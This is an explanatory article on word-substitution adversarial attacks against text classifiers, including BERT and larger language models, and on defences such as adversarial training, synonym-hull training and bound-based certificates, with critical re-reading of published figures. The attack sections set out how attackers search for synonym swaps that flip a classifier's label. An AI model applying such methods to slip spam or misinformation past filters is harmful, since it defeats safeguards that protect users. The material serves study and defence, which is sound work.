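# Adversarial training, ensembles, uncertainty estimation and explanation-based trust checks for text classifiers

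## How text classifiers are attacked and how a defence is measured

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, favourable and unfavourable film reviews, or sports and business news. Mail filters and content moderation on social media rely on these models. A classifier learns from labelled examples and is usually judged by its accuracy, the share of correct predictions on test texts not used in training.

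An accurate text classifier can still have two weaknesses. First, a spammer can reword a message until the filter misclassifies it, even though a human would still recognise it as spam. Second, a classifier can be right for reasons unrelated to the class, in which case its accuracy may fall sharply on new data. Engineers have three main defences. Adversarial training adds texts altered to raise the model's error to the training data, so that the model learns to resist such changes. Ensembles combine several predictions by vote or average. Uncertainty estimation tries to measure how much a prediction can be trusted. A newer idea, the automated trust check, tests whether the words behind a correct prediction are related in meaning to the predicted class.

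### From words to a probability

A classifier first splits a text into words or pieces of words and looks each one up in a table of embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, which training has arranged so that words with similar uses lie close together. Further layers mix these lists, so that "light" comes out differently beside "comedy" and beside "bulb", and reduce them to one score per class. A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities:

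pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the score for class k, and the sum runs over all classes. Scores of 2.0 for spam and 0.5 for not spam give a spam probability of 82%. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The formula does not guarantee that 82% of messages given this probability are spam (such agreement is called calibration). Wrong predictions can also have fairly high confidence. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, show a handwritten 7 that an image classifier recognised with 99.9% confidence. After they altered the pixels, the same model labelled it a 1 with 71% confidence.

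### What a word-substitution attack does

An adversarial example is an input altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still give it the original label. The most common way to make one from text is a word-substitution attack. The attacker takes a text that the classifier gets right, works out which words matter most to the prediction, and tries near-synonyms for them. The attacker keeps each swap that lowers the probability of the correct class and stops when the predicted class changes. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, alter a film review that praises "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking" by replacing "powerful" with "emphatic" and "dramatic" with "whopping".

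Attacks on images came before attacks on text and are easier because pixel brightness varies continuously. An attacker can compute the gradient, which shows how the model's error responds to a tiny change in each input number, and shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. Hummel and colleagues did this to a small digit classifier with 98.6% accuracy. One gradient step reduced its accuracy to 1.7%, and twenty smaller steps reduced it to 0.4%, with each pixel changing by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

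An attacker can't move a word a tenth of the way from "film" to "movie", so they have to search among whole words. A twenty-word review with ten synonyms for each word has more than 10²⁰ possible versions. Edits made without a search may achieve little. When Hummel and colleagues applied a fixed list of edits to a few spam messages (digits for letters, stray spaces, a polite closing phrase), none of the messages passed their filter as legitimate. That result is little evidence of how the filter would perform against an attacker who does search. The finite vocabulary also helps the defender, who can list the permitted swaps and try to prove that none of them changes a prediction.

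The other difference is harder to deal with. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two images with different pixels can look identical to a person, while two different sentences never do, so someone has to decide which changes to a sentence count as small.

### What the attacker knows

That decision is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. An attacker with the least knowledge submits texts and sees only the predicted class. If the service also returns probabilities, the attacker can tell whether each swap brings the text closer to fooling the classifier. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute gradients, and this full access is called "white-box". *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla,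 Krauter and colleagues, 2025) calls access to probabilities "grey-box", while other researchers use "black-box" for both this and access to labels alone.

Access to a model's gradients does not always make an attack more damaging. *WADBERT* (2026), which tests a classifier of web requests, found that the one attack using gradients succeeded more often than four that did not. Singh and colleagues found the reverse on film reviews, where a gradient-guided attack reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, to 60%, and an attack without gradients reduced it to 36%. The gradient-guided attack was more efficient, however, needing about 18 queries per text compared with 63 for the other.

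The most dangerous attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. This is called an adaptive attack, and a defence that has never faced one is unproven. For example, Hummel and colleagues raised accuracy under a moderate attack from 32% to 47% by reducing their images to sixteen brightness levels, but they had made the attack images against the undefended model. An attacker who expected the reduction could plan around it. Hummel and colleagues also cite earlier work by Carlini and Wagner in which many apparently successful defences failed against stronger or adaptive attacks.

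### The measures

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered texts. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts still classified correctly after the attacker has tried to change them. The attack success rate covers only attacked texts that were classified correctly before the attack, and is the share of those whose predicted class the attack changes.

In an invented example, a classifier labels 920 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an attack flips 690 of those. That leaves 230 correct texts, so accuracy under attack is 230/1,000, or 23%. The attack's success rate is 690/920, or 75%. Accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate (0.92 × 0.25 = 0.23).

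Quoting only one of these measures can make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a defended version of the same classifier gets 800 of 1,000 texts right and the attack flips 560 of them. The attack's success rate has fallen from 75% to 70%, but accuracy under attack has risen only from 23% to 24%, and accuracy on ordinary texts has dropped by twelve points. Attacks on text take so much computing that researchers usually attack a sample; *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses 1,000 random test texts from each dataset. With a sample of that size, a result of 23% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, so a one-point rise could easily be due to chance.

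Some defences flag suspected attacks without changing the classifier's prediction. These detectors give each text a suspicion score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a text counts as altered. The false-positive rate is the share of unaltered texts that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more unaltered texts. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that a random altered text scores higher than a random unaltered one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

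AUROC can make a detector look better than it will be in use, because it averages performance over all false-positive rates, while performance at very low rates matters most. Even a 1% false-positive rate would produce 1,000 false alarms a day on a mail server that receives 100,000 legitimate messages daily. AUROC and the detection rate at a fixed low false-positive rate can both be used for any two-class classifier. *Modeling the Attack* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.96 under synonym replacement for a detector of machine-written text. Against a mixture of word-level changes, with the false-positive rate held to 1%, the same detector caught 53% of the machine-written texts.

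### Many adversarial texts are not fair tests

Altered texts often no longer deserve their old label, although all of these numbers assume that they do. Morris and colleagues examined two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, and asked human judges to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 with a pass mark of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, and 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors. In one favourable review, a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier switched its prediction to negative, which is hard to call a mistake.

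Morris and colleagues then gave TextFooler stricter rules. Each replacement had to be much closer to the original word in embedding space, and the whole sentence had to stay close to its original and pass a grammar checker. The judges' average ratings rose to about 4. The success rate against BERT, which had been between 85% and 95% on five datasets, fell to between 5% and 15%. When they dropped only the rule about the closeness of words, it climbed back to between 53% and 87%, so most of the attack's apparent success had come from a loose standard for synonyms.

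A robustness figure means little without the rules that produced it, and strict rules do not give the true figure any more than loose ones do. A spammer does not need good grammar, only a message that still works on its reader, and Morris and colleagues accept that some situations call for looser rules.

Later attacks have the same problem, and automatic similarity scores are evidently a poor substitute for human judgement in detecting it. The attack that Fazla and colleagues built changed the classifier's decision on about 97% of the texts it targeted across five misinformation tasks. On the fact-checking task, the texts it altered to fool the strongest of the three classifiers scored 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Human assessors judged a sample from that task, nearly all of it aimed at the same classifier, and found that 7% of the texts kept their meaning,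 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsense.

### How exposed recent classifiers are

Even with that caution, undefended models still do badly in recent measurements. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let the attacker see only the predicted class and capped the number of queries. The attack's success rate against BERT was between 78% and 99.6%, depending on the dataset and the cap. With 50 queries per text, it was 91% on short film reviews. Larger language models did somewhat better. The attack succeeded on 72% of the film reviews and 51% of longer Yelp reviews against a 2025 variant of GPT-4o mini, and on about 90% and 63% against LLaMA 2, an open model from 2023. None of these is a leading model of 2026, so the results do not establish how one would perform as a classifier.

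Every label-only attack in the comparison starts by replacing randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the predicted class changes, and all of them have the same success rate. This step takes little skill. The harder step is bringing the text back towards the original without changing the class back. The new method left 14% of the words in a film review changed, compared with 22% to 31% for the other label-only attacks.

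Guo and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to label a sample of the altered texts. For the new method, the volunteers gave the original label to 70% of the short film reviews and 91% of the longer ones. If only 70% of the successful attacks on short reviews preserved the original label, the 94% success rate with 100 queries falls to about 66%, which still means the classifier fails on most of the short reviews attacked. The true rate is probably a little higher, since volunteers would misread some unaltered reviews too.

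An attack's measured success depends on the dataset and on the attacker's rules. In tests by Singh and colleagues, the strongest attack cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 84% to 20%, but on AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, only from 95% to 73%, a success rate of 23%. Guo and colleagues report success rates of 78% to 88% against BERT on AG News, although both teams took their BERT from the same software library. The attacks differ in how they search for changes to the text and in which changes they allow, so a robustness figure for BERT has no clear meaning unless it specifies both.

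### Right for the wrong reasons

The second weakness can arise without an attacker. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to distinguish messages in an atheism newsgroup from messages in a Christianity newsgroup. It reached 94% accuracy on test messages, but some of its predictions relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

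A pattern like this is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the class in the training data but has no real connection with it. Ordinary testing could not expose the shortcut because the test messages came from the same newsgroups, so it worked on them too. When Ribeiro and colleagues tried the classifier on web pages about the two subjects, accuracy was 57%, not far above guessing. After they removed many of the misleading words and retrained it, accuracy fell to 89% on the newsgroup test but rose to 69% on the web pages, so choosing between the two versions by test accuracy would have meant picking the worse one.

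### Which words drove the prediction

Finding a shortcut requires knowing what the classifier relied on. Word attribution scores each word by its contribution to a prediction, and work on defences repeatedly uses three ways of computing these scores.

Deletion is the simplest. Remove a word, or put a blank marker in its place, and see how far the score of the predicted class falls:

importance of w = z(text) − z(text without w)

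This takes one query per word. It can miss redundant words, because when "dreadful" and "awful" both occur, removing either may barely change the classifier's output. Ribeiro and colleagues saw a related failure in a method that removes words one at a time. It did badly on decision trees, where removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged.

Gradients can rank the words in a text by importance without removing any of them. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, compute how strongly the model's loss (the error measure used in training) responds to small changes in each embedding. For each word, they add up the lengths of the gradients for its pieces. One backward pass through the network is enough to rank every word, but it requires access to the model. A length also has no sign, so the score doesn't indicate which class a word favours.

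LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the newsgroup paper, needs only the classifier's answers. It makes many copies of the text with random words missing and records the classifier's probability for each copy. It then fits a simple additive model, with one weight per word and a limit on the number of words, by minimising

Σ π(copy) × (classifier's probability − simple model's estimate)²

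where π gives more influence to copies that stay close to the original. The weights are easy to read. In a version of the newsgroup example in *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023), "Posting" has a weight of 0.15 for atheism, which means that removing the word should lower the probability of atheism from 0.58 to 0.43.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers that used at most ten words per text, so the words behind each prediction were known. LIME recovered over 90% of them. This is evidence that its explanations are faithful, meaning they accurately reflect what the model computed. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person. LIME has to query the classifier on many altered copies of each text. Fazla and colleagues, who used LIME to choose which words to replace in an attack, cut the number of copies per text from 5,000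 to 500 to make the method practical.

The defences and the trust check address four different properties of a prediction. Adversarial training is meant to keep the label the same when the wording changes. Ensembles show whether several predictions agree, and uncertainty estimation measures how sure the model is. The trust check tests whether the prediction relies on relevant words. In *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues (2024) try to do this by measuring how close the words in a LIME explanation are to the name of the class in embedding space. For the word "Post", they found a similarity of 0.054 to "Christianity" and 0.065 to "Atheism", on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1.

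## How adversarial training is done on text

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier until its average error on the training texts is low. Adversarial training aims for a low error on the most harmful permitted version of each text. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, write this goal as a minimum over a maximum, which in simplified notation is:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

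Here x is the text as the network receives it, a sequence of word embeddings, and y is the correct class. θ is the set of numbers that training can adjust. δ is a change to the text, and S is the set of changes an attacker may make. L is the loss, usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct class, so it is 0.2 at a probability of 82% and 1.2 at 30%. E is the average over the training data.

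The inner step, the maximum, keeps the classifier fixed and looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer step, the minimum, keeps that change fixed and adjusts θ to lower the resulting loss. Suppose a review has a loss of 0.2 as written, and its three permitted rewordings have losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2. Training then uses the third rewording. After θ is adjusted, a different rewording may have the highest loss, so the search has to start again.

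The inner step is hard because a text can be reworded in too many ways to try them all. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) used IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable. With a short list of synonyms for each word, the median review had 10³¹ permitted rewordings. Methods therefore replace the maximum loss with either the highest loss found by a search or a calculated upper limit. A search may miss the worst change and so underestimate the maximum, and a classifier trained on its results comes with no guarantee. An upper limit is never too low, so it can support a proof of robustness. If it is far too high, though, the classifier loses accuracy by resisting changes that no attacker could make.

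### Shifting the embeddings

The inner step becomes cheap if the imagined attacker moves embeddings instead of swapping words, because gradients then show which way to go. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, take a single step of fixed size:

r = −ε · g / ‖g‖, where g = ∇ₛ log p(y | s; θ)

The embeddings of all the words in a text, joined end to end, form one long list of numbers, s. Adversarial training shifts s by −εg/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct class with respect to s. The minus sign points the shift towards lower probability. Dividing by the gradient's length ‖g‖ keeps only its direction, so the shift has total size ε for every text. For example, if s had just two numbers and g were (3, 4), ‖g‖ would be 5, and with ε = 0.5 the shift would be (−0.3, −0.4).

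In each training update, the network first processes the original text, and a backward pass gives g. The network then processes the text again with r added to its embeddings. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum of the two losses, treating r as a constant.

A network could defeat this training by learning embeddings so large that a shift of fixed size has little effect. Miyato and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the embeddings so that each dimension has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the training text.

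The direction of the shift matters a great deal, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient and so barely changes the loss. Miyato and colleagues tested random shifts as a control, and every version of adversarial training did better than every version with random noise. Their best result on IMDB came from a variant that needs no labels, so it can also learn from unlabelled reviews. It looks for the shift that most changes the classifier's predicted probabilities and trains the network to keep them the same under that shift. This variant reduced the error rate on ordinary test reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%.

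That gain was the purpose of the method. A vocabulary fills only a finite set of points in the embedding space, so a shifted embedding will almost always match no word, and an attacker who can only submit text cannot send it. Miyato and colleagues therefore present their method as a regulariser, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, and explicitly not as a defence.

A single step also assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line. FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues, starts from a small random shift and takes K shorter steps, computing a new gradient each time:

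δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · g(δₜ) / ‖g(δₜ)‖ )

In this formula, g is the gradient of the loss and α is the step size. The step has a plus sign because it is meant to increase the loss. The operator Π shortens the total shift to length ε if it is longer than that.

Repeated steps take a lot of computation because each one needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, while ordinary training needs only one of each per update. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the shift can also produce the gradient for the parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB saves these parameter gradients, averages them over the K steps and updates the parameters once at the end. This is roughly equivalent to training on a batch K times as large, made up of increasingly harmful versions of the same texts. An earlier method updated the parameters after every step, so each shift had been computed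 for a slightly different network.

Zhu and colleagues say they also wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary text. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests, adversarial training raised BERT's average score from 78.3 to 79.4, and that of RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same family, from 88.5 to 88.8. In image classification, by contrast, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, by as much as 10 to 15 points.

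They also argue that an attacker who can move embeddings is strictly stronger than one who has to use real words, since the first can reach points that the second cannot. This holds only if the permitted shifts also reach all the real synonyms. A synonym further away than ε lies outside the region the training covers. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, tested this on IMDB with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read. They trained it on shifts like those of Miyato and colleagues, applied to each word separately, and kept the best of several shift sizes. Its accuracy under GeneticAttack was 20.1%, compared with 1.0% without any defence, so the shifts helped, but most reviews were still open to attack.

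### Training on real substitutions

The alternative is to make the inner step produce text that an attacker could actually send. Researchers had done this before 2021, mostly with attacks too slow for regular use in training. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, built a faster attack for the purpose, called A2T. It alters a text in four steps:

1. Rank the words by gradient. A word's importance is the sum of the absolute values in its gradient, averaged over the pieces if the model splits the word.
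2. Starting with the most important word, look up its nearest neighbours in a special set of embeddings, adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and opposites far apart.
3. Throw out any replacement with a different part of speech, and any that moves the sentence too far from its original meaning according to DistilBERT, a smaller and faster relative of BERT.
4. Continue word by word until the predicted class changes.

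A2T saves computation in the first and third steps. TextFooler ranks words by deleting them one at a time, which can take hundreds of forward passes for a long review, and it measures similarity with a model that can need 9 GB of graphics memory. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews. It took 8,760 seconds when gradient ranking replaced deletion, and A2T took 5,988 seconds.

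Even at six seconds per review, the attack is too slow to run on every batch during training, as researchers do with images. The models it relies on also take up memory that the classifier needs. Yoo and Qi therefore generate the altered texts in bulk. They first train for one epoch (one complete pass through the training data) on the original texts. Before each of three further epochs, they shuffle the data and attack texts until the successful alterations amount to 20% of the training set, skipping any text on which the attack fails. They then train on the original and altered texts together, giving each altered text its original label and weighting the two losses equally.

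For their 20,000 training reviews, 20% means 4,000 altered texts per epoch. At the measured speed, generating them takes at least six and a half hours on one machine, and longer when attacks fail. Another drawback of working in bulk is that late in an epoch, the classifier is training on texts that fooled an earlier version of itself. Using more altered texts would not necessarily help. Yoo and Qi tried shares from zero to 100% with BERT on IMDB, and 20% gave the most robust model.

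Every altered text keeps its old label, so a substitution that reverses the meaning trains the classifier on a wrong label. Yoo and Qi show that the source of the replacements matters with a second version of A2T, which takes them from BERT. BERT's replacements fit the sentence but may not keep its meaning, since "dreadful" fits most sentences about films as well as "wonderful" does. Training on these texts tended to lower accuracy on unaltered ones, which Yoo and Qi attribute to replacements that changed the meaning.

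### Searching a whole region of synonyms

A2T trains on one altered version of a text at a time and ignores the rest. Dong and colleagues go back to embeddings, but draw the permitted region around the actual synonyms. Their method, ASCC, uses the convex hull. For points on a sheet of paper, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all of them. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of the embeddings v₁ to v_T of a word and its synonyms:

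v̂ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_T v_T, with every w ≥ 0 and all of them adding up to 1

For "good" with the synonyms "fine" and "decent", the weights might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The hull is the smallest convex region that contains every synonym. A ball around the original word either misses some synonyms or includes a lot of space without any, and a box has corners far from all of them.

The inner step searches for the most harmful weights. ASCC computes the weights from scores with the softmax function, so gradient steps can change the scores freely and the weights still add up to 1. An even mixture of three synonyms is not a word, so ASCC subtracts a penalty that is large for spread-out weights and zero when all the weight is on one word. With a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters over neighbouring words, accuracy under the PWWS attack was 61.6% without the penalty and 75.7%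 with it at the setting Dong and colleagues chose.

For each batch, ASCC takes ten gradient steps to find the mixture weights. It then trains the classifier to label the original text correctly and to give almost the same probabilities for the harmful mixture. Training also updates the embeddings, because the mixture depends on the embeddings of all the synonyms. To measure how much the embeddings contribute, Dong and colleagues froze the trained embeddings and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. Its accuracy under GeneticAttack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM built on standard embeddings, which means that the standard embeddings accounted for much of the weakness. The new LSTM's accuracy on ordinary reviews was about four points lower.

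With full ASCC training, the LSTM's accuracy under the same attack was 79.0%, compared with 20.1% from training on a ball. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, but its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 92.2% to 77.5%, a large loss for a filter in practical use.

In these tests the attacker used the same synonym lists as the defender. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* includes a harsher comparison, in which TextFooler attacks BERT on IMDB using its own default rules for synonyms. BERT with ASCC had 19.4% accuracy under this attack, and undefended BERT had 10.3%. This ASCC model had 87.8% accuracy on ordinary reviews, so its training was probably milder. Still, the gap between 70% and 19% suggests that much of the protection does not extend to synonyms outside the list. ASCC also offers no guarantee for synonyms inside the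 list, because ten gradient steps can miss the worst point.

### Bounding the worst case

Jia and colleagues replace the search with an upper limit on the loss, which they calculate by interval bound propagation. For each word, they find the lowest and highest values in each dimension across the embeddings of the word and its permitted synonyms. These ranges form a box that contains all of those embeddings.

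The ranges then pass through the network layer by layer. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes 2a − 3b + 1, with a between 0.7 and 1.0 and b between −0.2 and 0.2. Its highest value is 3.6, from the largest a and the smallest b, and its lowest is 1.8, from the smallest a and the largest b. The next layer receives the range from 1.8 to 3.6 and repeats the procedure. Where a network multiplies two uncertain numbers, as an LSTM does, the smallest and largest of the four products of their extreme values give the range.

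The result is a range for the loss that covers every combination of synonyms, including any that attacks would miss. If the classifier is right even at the worst end of the range, this is a certificate, a proof that no permitted substitution changes the prediction. But if the range includes an error, the classifier may still be right on every rewording.

Training lowers the upper limit U together with the ordinary loss:

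(1 − κ) · L + κ · U

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1. Jia and colleagues begin with boxes shrunk to the original words and gradually expand them to full size while raising κ, because starting with the full boxes makes training harder. They also add a trainable layer directly after the standard embeddings, which learns to arrange synonyms so they fit tightly in a box.

This raised accuracy under attack on IMDB to 75%, from 8% with ordinary training and 35% with training on extra altered copies of the reviews. The share of reviews with a certificate can't exceed 75%, because no attack within the permitted set can succeed on a certified review.

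The method lets every number vary independently, so it counts combinations that no choice of words could produce, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. Networks with few layers can tolerate this, but in a test described in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), interval bounds produced no certified result for BERT because they grow exponentially with depth and become too loose to use. Interval training also lowers accuracy on ordinary text, even in shallow networks. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, a bidirectional LSTM labelled 77.6% of ordinary IMDB reviews correctly with interval training and 89.1% with ordinary training.

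### Limiting how steeply the output can change

The method in that July 2025 paper, the growth bound matrix, limits the network's slopes. For each output i and each input number j, it calculates a value Mᵢⱼ that the slope of the output never exceeds, whatever the input. If each input number changes by δⱼ, the output can change by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

An invented example shows how this leads to a certificate. The text is "great film", and each embedding is a single number. The classifier's score for "favourable" is 1.2 higher than its score for "unfavourable". "Great" is at 0.9, and its permitted synonyms are "fine" at 0.7 and "grand" at 1.0, so the first number can change by at most 0.2. "Film" is at 0.1, with "movie" at 0.2 and "picture" at −0.2, so the second can change by at most 0.3. Suppose the lead of 1.2 can change by no more than 3 per unit of the first number and 1 per unit of the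 second. It can then shrink by at most

3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.9

"Favourable" still leads by at least 0.3, so the classifier would choose it for all nine versions of the text, and we know this without running it on the other eight.

If we add "decent", at 0.5, to the synonyms of "great", the first number can change by 0.4 and the lead can shrink by as much as 1.5, so the certificate no longer holds. The classifier might still label "decent film" correctly, because 3 is its steepest slope anywhere and the slope near these words may be lower.

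Training adds the sum of all the slope limits to the loss as a penalty, which pushes the network to change its output less when the input changes. This method needs no altered texts and no search. The limits come directly from the filter weights in a CNN but take more calculation in a bidirectional LSTM. Even so, an epoch of LSTM training on IMDB took 25 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 53 seconds for interval bounds.

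On IMDB, the bidirectional LSTM had 89.6% accuracy on ordinary reviews and between 76.8% and 84.3% under three attacks, which is better than four earlier defences in the same table. On BERT, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 10.3% to 90.6% in a test on 500 reviews, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary reviews. The gains were smaller for S4, a newer type of sequence network, which had between 43% and 53% accuracy under attack.

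These results include no certificates, although the paper describes the 84.3% as certified robust accuracy. That figure is the accuracy under an attack called PSO. It shows only that one search failed on those reviews, and other rewordings could still fool the classifier. The paper gives formulas for the slopes of an LSTM cell, an S4 cell and a CNN layer, but none for the layers of BERT. It also doesn't report how many texts the calculation in the example above would work for.

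A follow-up from June 2026 adds a second penalty. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit the curvature of the network, that is, how quickly its slopes change. They argue that some attacks combine substitutions whose joint effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and that limiting curvature limits such combinations. With Tᵢⱼₖ as the curvature limit for each pair of input numbers, their bound on the change in an output is

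Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

Adding the positive second term loosens the guarantee, although Bouri and colleagues describe the result as tighter. M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself. In the "great film" example, a curvature limit of 2 for every pair would reduce the guaranteed lead from 0.3 to 0.05. The second term would be needed if the first used the network's actual slope at the given text instead of M. With the current formula, any benefit has to come from training, if the extra penalty produces a smoother network. For LSTMs, they compute the curvature limit only for the last cell in each direction, which doesn't cover the whole path from an early word to the output.

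The reported gains are large, up to 23.4 points over the 2025 method on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topics. However, Bouri and colleagues count accuracy under attack only on texts that the classifier labelled correctly beforehand. The 2025 tests drew on randomly sampled texts, and the newer comparison repeats those figures unchanged. Multiplying the new figures by accuracy on ordinary texts puts them on the same footing, as here for the PSO attack:

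| Dataset and network | Ordinary accuracy, 2026 method | Under attack, as reported | Under attack, share of all texts | 2025 method, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% | 84.3% |
| IMDB, two-directional LSTM | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% | 67.3% |
| Yahoo! Answers, two-directional LSTM | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% | 68.6% |

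By this measure, the 2026 method does worse in all four cases. It also does worse against the other two attacks in the comparison, although one of those gaps is under a point. The conversion is approximate, because the ordinary accuracy comes from the full test set and the attack results come from samples of 1,000, but it is enough to show that the benefit of the curvature penalty is still unproven. On Yahoo! Answers, the CNN also lost nine points of ordinary accuracy compared with ordinary training.

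### Comparing the variants

The table compares the computation each method needs with that of ordinary training, which makes one forward and one backward pass per update. The table counts these two together as one pass.

| Method | What it trains against | Guarantee | Extra work in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single embedding shift | One small shift, usually matching no word | None | About one extra pass |
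| FreeLB | A series of K such shifts | None | K − 1 extra passes |
| A2T | Real substitutions found by a search | None | An attack on part of the training set before each epoch |
| ASCC | Mixtures of listed synonyms | None | About ten extra passes |
| Interval bounds | Every combination of listed synonyms | A certificate for some texts, in shallow networks | Upper and lower limits calculated at every layer |
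| Growth bounds | Steep responses to any change | Possible in principle, but no certified share reported | A penalty calculated from the network itself |

All of this extra computation happens during training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as an undefended one. Methods that certify robustness by voting on many randomly altered copies of a text, as in *SAFER* (2020), are slower to run because they need many predictions for each text, but they work with any network.

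The certificates in the table also depend on the defender's list of synonyms. Jia and colleagues allow at most eight neighbours per word, so the proof doesn't cover a spammer who uses a substitute outside that list. It also doesn't cover inserted or deleted words, since the bounds compare texts position by position and assume that the length stays the same.

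## How much adversarial training helps and where it fails

Most of the results so far come from researchers who chose the tests for their own defences, which makes the results hard to compare. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven defences on BERT under the same rules. Its figures are five years old, but newer papers still copy them.

### One set of rules for every defence

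Li and colleagues used AG News, whose items average 44 words, and IMDB, whose film reviews average 208. They attacked 1,000 random test texts from each with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, which takes its replacement words from BERT. Each attack had to keep the text's similarity to the original, as scored automatically, at 0.84 or higher. It could consider at most 50 replacements per word and change at most 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a review. It could also make at most 50 queries for each word in the text. For an average review, these limits allow about 20 changed words and 10,400 queries.

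The defender had no access to the attacker's synonym list, so defences that need one, such as ASCC, used a list built from different embeddings. The table shows accuracy for the main kinds of adversarial training.

| Training of BERT | AG News, ordinary | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
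| With adversarial examples added | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

Every method helped, but even the best left the classifier wrong on about half the texts under attack. The best method was FreeLB++, a small change that Li and colleagues made to FreeLB. FreeLB limits the total shift of the embeddings to a small length ε, usually around 0.01, and FreeLB++ removes this limit. Without it, the number of steps determines how large a region the training covers, because each step has a fixed length α and t steps can move the embeddings by roughly tα at most. Li and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB.

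A larger region includes more of each word's real synonyms, which may explain the gain. In a separate test on AG News, accuracy under TextFooler was 30.5% with ε at 0.01 and 45.8% with no limit. Accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps and then declined. Li and colleagues suggest that with more steps, the shifted texts no longer resemble the originals. FreeLB++ also slowed attacks, raising the average number of queries TextFooler needed per film review from 488 for undefended BERT to 1,026.

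The improvement did not extend to every attack. Under BERT-Attack on AG News, FreeLB++ did two points worse than FreeLB, though that gap is within the margin of error for 1,000 texts.

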